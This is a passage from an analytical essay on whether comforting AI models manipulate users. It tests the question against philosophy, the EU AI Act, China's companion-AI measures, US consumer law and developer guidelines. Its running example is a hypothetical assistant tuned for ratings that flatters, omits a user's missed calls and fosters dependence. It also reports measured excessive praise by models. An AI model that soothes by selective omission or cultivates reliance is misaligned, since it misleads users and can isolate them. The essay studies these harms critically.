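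Cohen's theory makes it easier to use the word without first agreeing on a definition. He thinks that no set of conditions is both necessary and sufficient for manipulation, and that an influence can be more or less manipulative depending on how closely it resembles the clearest cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the features he has in mind. This is roughly how they apply to three kinds of comfort:

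| Feature | A friend who calls to cheer Mara up | Mara's assistant | Amélie and the widow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone means to operate the person like a mechanism | No | To some extent | Yes |
| The influence works by getting into her head | A little | Yes | Yes |
| It exploits a psychological vulnerability | No | Perhaps her loneliness | Yes, her grief |
| It isn't transparent | No | Partly | Yes |
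| It has effects she doesn't want | Rarely | Perhaps fewer calls to friends | Unclear |
| It differs from what one would expect in the situation | No | Perhaps, if she expects candid advice | Yes |

People could reasonably disagree about several of these entries. Still, Amélie comes out as the clearest manipulator of the three, although she is also the most selfless. This fits Cohen's view that how manipulative an influence is and how bad it is are separate questions. The assistant falls between Amélie and the friend, and it would be closer to the friend if the developer told Mara how the replies had been tuned and corrected the ones that misled her.

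The word "manipulative" may therefore still be accurate, but the objection gives critics a useful test. Anyone who calls an assistant manipulative should be able to describe what it does to people without using the word, and should withdraw the charge if they can't.

### What makes comfort suspect

No single feature makes comfort manipulative, but it is more suspect the more of these apply:

- The influence created the want that it satisfies. If Mara still preferred the assistant after a few months away from it, the fact that she wants it would count for much more.
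- The comfort would continue even if it started to harm her. This is where it differs from the kindness of a good friend or therapist, who would notice and change what they were doing.
- Nobody had good reason to think she would welcome this kind of influence. Amélie's good intentions don't make up for this, and a developer can usually ask.
- The comfort takes away a feeling that would have led her to find something out. This is a reason to object even if feelings are part of good reasoning.
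- The developer chose the comfort for its effect on her and didn't check whether it was good for her. We can establish this from the developer's conduct, without looking down on her choices.
- The flattery, the omissions and the dependence all come from the same tuning. Where they do, the word "manipulation" adds something that the plainer words leave out.

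## Where laws and developers' rules draw the line

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, but a law against it has to be clear enough for a company to know what is banned and for a regulator to prove a violation. Most of the rules that might apply to Mara's assistant can be broken without a false statement, but many of them require harm, which can be just as hard to prove.

### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

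Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act lists the uses of AI that are banned outright. Since February 2, 2025, Article 5(1)(a) has banned a kind of manipulation that meets four conditions:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques aim to distort people's behavior, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
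4. The result causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The original proposal mentioned only subliminal techniques. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that manipulative and deceptive techniques were added after amendments from the European Parliament. Since any one of the three is enough, a system can break the rule by manipulating people without deceiving them.

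The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) explain how the Commission reads the ban. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. One of their examples, which involves nothing false, is a system that uses background sounds or images to make people so anxious that they act in ways that seriously harm them.

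The guidelines say that manipulation is covert in most cases, but they also cover people who know about an influence and still can't control or resist it. This departs from the hidden-influence view, on which a guilt trip you see through is at most a failed attempt at manipulation.

The European Commission thinks the ban can apply even when no human intended any manipulation, although the word "purposefully" suggests that someone must. For example, a system might learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they raised its scores in training on human feedback. That could describe Mara's assistant. Manipulation that is "merely incidental" is exempt, but if significant harm was reasonably likely, the developer must have taken appropriate precautions. In practice this comes close to Baron's idea that a manipulator can be reckless without intending to lead anyone astray.

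This is a generous reading of "purposefully", and a court might not accept it. A company facing a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, would have good reason to argue for a narrower one. The guidelines offer some support for that argument, because they say the bans should be interpreted narrowly given how high the fines are.

### Lawful appeals to emotion

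According to the European Commission, the Act allows persuasion that appeals to emotions as well as reason, provided that the system is open about its aims and how it works, gives accurate and relevant information, and helps people judge that information for themselves.

In one of its examples, the Commission calls it persuasion when a company analyzes customers' emotions, with their knowledge, to give them better support. In another, it calls it manipulation when a company uses similar technology to secretly work out when shoppers are in the mood to pay more and shows them expensive products at that moment.

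Consent matters too. The guidelines allow a language course to use subliminal techniques if its users know about them and freely agree. This seems right, and close to what we said about the woman who sets an app to make her stretch every afternoon.

The guidelines also discuss two AI companions. One imitates human emotions, makes people emotionally dependent on it and encourages addiction-like behavior, which could lead to significant harm such as suicidal behavior. The other is also designed to seem human, which keeps people more engaged, but it isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. Only the first could fall under the ban. So the Commission doesn't object to a companion that comforts people, or even to one designed to make them want to talk to it more.

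The legal outcome then depends almost entirely on whether the harm is significant. The European Commission suggests considering how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The Commission accepts that psychological harm can build up slowly and is difficult to measure.

Article 5(1)(b) gives extra protection to people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. According to the guidelines, loneliness isn't on the list because anyone can be lonely, but exploiting someone's loneliness could still fall under Article 5(1)(a).

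### China's rules on emotional dependence

A Chinese law deals with comfort much more directly. In April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (2026) and four other agencies issued interim measures on AI services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. The measures took effect on July 15, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026).

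Under Article 8, a provider may not cater to users so excessively that it induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. It also may not use emotional manipulation ("psychological" manipulation in a Japanese translation of the measures) to get users to make unreasonable decisions that harm their lawful rights and interests. Neither ban mentions falsehood or concealment. Dependence has its own clause, so a regulator doesn't have to decide whether causing it is manipulation.

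Other articles regulate how a service is designed:

- Article 10 forbids providers to make it a goal to replace people's social contact, control their psychology or induce addiction and dependence.
- Under Article 18, providers must tell people that they are talking to an AI. They must remind them again if they show signs of excessive dependence, and ask them to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use.
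- Article 19 requires an easy way to leave and forbids providers to obstruct a user's exit by continuing the conversation. This seems to rule out the messages that companion apps used to delay goodbyes.

But the measures do allow services to comfort users. They encourage services that keep elderly people company, and if a user shows extreme emotions, Article 13 requires the provider to produce calming content and encourage her to seek help.

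The word "excessively" is a weak point because the measures don't say how much catering is too much. The regulator will have to decide case by case. Safety assessments may help, since they must cover how long people use the service. Providers must submit them before launching a service and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

China's fines are far smaller than the EU's. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the highest at about $30,000, for violations that endanger someone's life or health and have harmful consequences. The authorities can also shut a service down, which is a much bigger threat to a large company.

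The measures' scope is unclear. When China published a draft, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) thought its impact would depend on whether it applied only to AI companions or to virtually all chatbots. The final text excludes work assistants and question-answering services that don't involve continuing emotional interaction, but it doesn't settle whether the measures cover a general-purpose assistant that someone talks to every night about her divorce.

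### Deceptive and unfair practices in the United States

American consumer law has long separated deception from other ways of mistreating customers. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive" practices, and each term has its own legal test.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, even if the company didn't intend to mislead them. It considers a practice unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. A practice can be unfair even if no one believes anything false. In 2022, for example, the FTC alleged that the maker of the video game *Fortnite* had used a confusing button layout that led players to buy things by accident. The company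 agreed to pay $245 million.

A charge of unfairness works best when people have lost money, even though it seems the natural one to bring against truthful manipulation. The FTC's 1980 policy statement says that emotional impact won't ordinarily make a practice unfair. A woman who had drifted away from her friends because of an app would probably have to show a more tangible injury, such as harm to her health. She would also have to explain why she couldn't have avoided it by closing the app.

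California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. If a reasonable person could be misled into thinking that a companion chatbot is human, its operator must make clear that it isn't. The operator must also have a procedure for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, it must remind users it knows are minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for damages.

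An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the service more. This rule would have restricted conditioning without requiring proof that a user believed anything false. Lawmakers dropped the rule before passing the bill.

What remains fits a contrast that Xin (2026) draws between the two countries in *价值嵌入与程序防御* ("Value Embedding and Procedural Defense"), which compares China's draft with laws in New York and California. On Xin's reading, the American laws let people decide what kind of relationship to have with an AI and intervene only to prevent extreme outcomes such as suicide, while China treats users as vulnerable and wants developers to build social values into the product. This explains why SB 243 offers so little to Mara, an adult who isn't suicidal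 and knows she is talking to a program.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain, among other things, how they test their companion chatbots for harm and how they make money from users' engagement. The FTC was gathering information and didn't accuse any of them of breaking the law.

### Banning one practice at a time

The EU's consumer law might cover some conduct that the AI Act doesn't, because it bans misleading and aggressive business practices without requiring significant harm. As the European Commission notes, the Court of Justice has held that even accurate information can mislead people if a company presents it in a way that distorts their decisions. This could apply to a selection of comforting truths if it affected a decision to buy or keep paying for something.

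The Commission also plans a Digital Fairness Act to address dark patterns and addictive design, among other things. The Commission's 2026 work program scheduled the proposal for the last quarter. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would still have to agree on a text, so the plan doesn't yet bind anyone.

Sunstein goes further in his 2025 book and proposes a right not to be manipulated. He describes manipulation roughly as trickery that doesn't respect a person's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. He recognizes that this would be vague as a legal rule and would probably cover too much, so he would start by prohibiting particular practices that are clearly harmful, such as tricking people into paying hidden fees.

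An approximate definition of manipulation is worth accepting because legislators can use it to pick out the worst practices and ban each one in precise terms. In court, it would then be enough to prove that a company hid a fee, without also proving that hiding it was trickery.

The approach works less well for comforting replies. A lawmaker could easily describe and ban a message that interrupts a goodbye, as China's measures more or less do. Describing a soothing reply that shouldn't have been soothing is much harder, because the same words might be just what one person needs but keep another from noticing that she owes her friend a call.

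### What developers ask of their own systems

Developers can write rules that would be too vague for a court. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, says that by default a model shouldn't mislead people with false statements or by deliberately withholding something that would materially change their understanding. Mara's two unreturned calls are a good example of the latter. The Model Spec also tells models not to flatter people or agree with them all the time, and not to steer them toward an agenda of the model's own, including through selective emphasis.

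In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on respecting people's real-world ties. It is meant to discourage replies that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the model, even if they think of it as a companion.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to think and behave, allows Claude to appeal to someone's emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. This rule is close to Noggle's idea of a fitting emotion. It would rule out Jack's use of Jill's fear of layoffs in their argument about the holidays, because the fear, though accurate, is irrelevant. The constitution also treats it as a warning sign if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing.

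On engagement, Anthropic compares Claude to a trusted friend, whom we return to because the friend does us good, not because we feel compelled to. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, which is the endorsement test again and has the same weakness. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

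Under both documents, Mara's assistant would fail if it left out the calls, whether or not this harmed her. But the documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and the 2026 measurements of excessive praise showed that the models don't always behave that way.

Nobody outside the companies can enforce these rules directly, but publishing them does have one legal consequence. If a company promises the public that it doesn't train its assistant to make people dependent, but does, the promise may be deceptive under American law. The company could then face a deception charge even if its assistant had never said anything false.

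### The tests side by side

| Text | Must anyone be misled? | Must the influence be hidden? | Must anyone intend it? | Must there be harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | No | No, though it usually is | No, according to the guidelines | Yes, significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it |
| China, Article 8 on dependence | No | No | The text doesn't say | Yes, to real relationships |
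| China, Article 8 on emotional manipulation | No | No | The text doesn't say | Yes, to lawful rights and interests |
| China, Article 10 | No | No | Yes, it concerns the service's goals | No |
| US ban on deceptive practices | Likely to be | No | No | No, but it must matter to people's choices |
| US ban on unfair practices | No | No | No | Yes, or likely: substantial and not reasonably avoidable |
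| California SB 243, disclosure rule | Likely to be, about whether the chatbot is human | No | No | Only to sue |
| Sunstein's proposed right | No, other trickery counts | Usually | Depends on the practice banned | Mainly a guide to what to ban first |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | No | No | For some rules | No |
| Anthropic's constitution | No | No, but secrecy is a warning sign | No | No |

Only two of these tests depend on people being misled, so the strict view that manipulation requires deception has had little influence on the people who write rules. The view may still be right, because legislators may want to ban some things that aren't manipulation. But a developer can't answer every legal complaint by producing transcripts that contain only true statements.

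### Mara's case before a regulator

Suppose Mara's assistant never mentioned the missed calls, and she lost touch with her friend and now rarely calls anyone. Regulators in the EU and China don't seem to have published any penalties for this kind of comfort yet, so we can only guess how they would approach it.

Under Article 5(1)(a), the first condition is easy to meet because the developer put the assistant on the market. For the second, a regulator could look at the training records, which might show that the reward model consistently scored soothing replies above candid ones. The developer would answer that any manipulation was incidental and present any tests it had run. This answer wouldn't be very convincing if it had never tested for excessive comfort.

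The third condition is harder to prove, because the regulator would have to say which decision the assistant distorted and show that Mara would otherwise have decided differently. Nobody can know whether she would have called her friend after a candid reply. But the European Commission says regulators can ask how a technique is likely to affect the average person in the group it targets. If the developer had given some users a more candid version, and they had called their friends more often, that would be good evidence.

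The case would probably fail on the fourth condition. Losing a friend can be a serious loss, but it is often reversible, and a regulator might not consider it significant harm. The four-week trial of warmer models wouldn't help the regulator, since it detected no effect on well-being. Mara's developer would surely also blame the divorce, since many people withdraw from their friends after one. The guidelines say that a developer may not be able to foresee that someone will become depressed because of things in her personal life that it doesn't know about. But Mara had been telling the assistant about her divorce every night, which weakens this defense.

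China's rule on dependence might suit Mara's case better if it covered her assistant, though Latham & Watkins think it unlikely that the measures reach providers based abroad. The rule has no threshold of significant harm, so damage to one old friendship might be enough. But the regulator would have to show that the assistant catered to her excessively, that she was dependent and that this damaged the friendship. Ninety evenings of use could reflect a preference rather than dependence, and phone records showing that she called her friends less wouldn't establish the reason.

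Article 10 avoids most of these problems because it concerns the developer's goals. An internal plan to make users dependent would be enough to violate it, even if no user were harmed. However, Mara's developer wanted high ratings, and could perhaps truthfully say that it never set out to make anyone dependent.

In both places, the developer has most of the evidence. It knows how the replies changed during training, and it can compare what users did with different versions of the assistant. If it never makes this comparison, the regulator has little evidence to use. The EU's guidelines partly address this, because a developer that took no precautions can't excuse the manipulation as incidental. But the regulator would still have to show that significant harm was likely, and the comparison would have been the best way to find that out.
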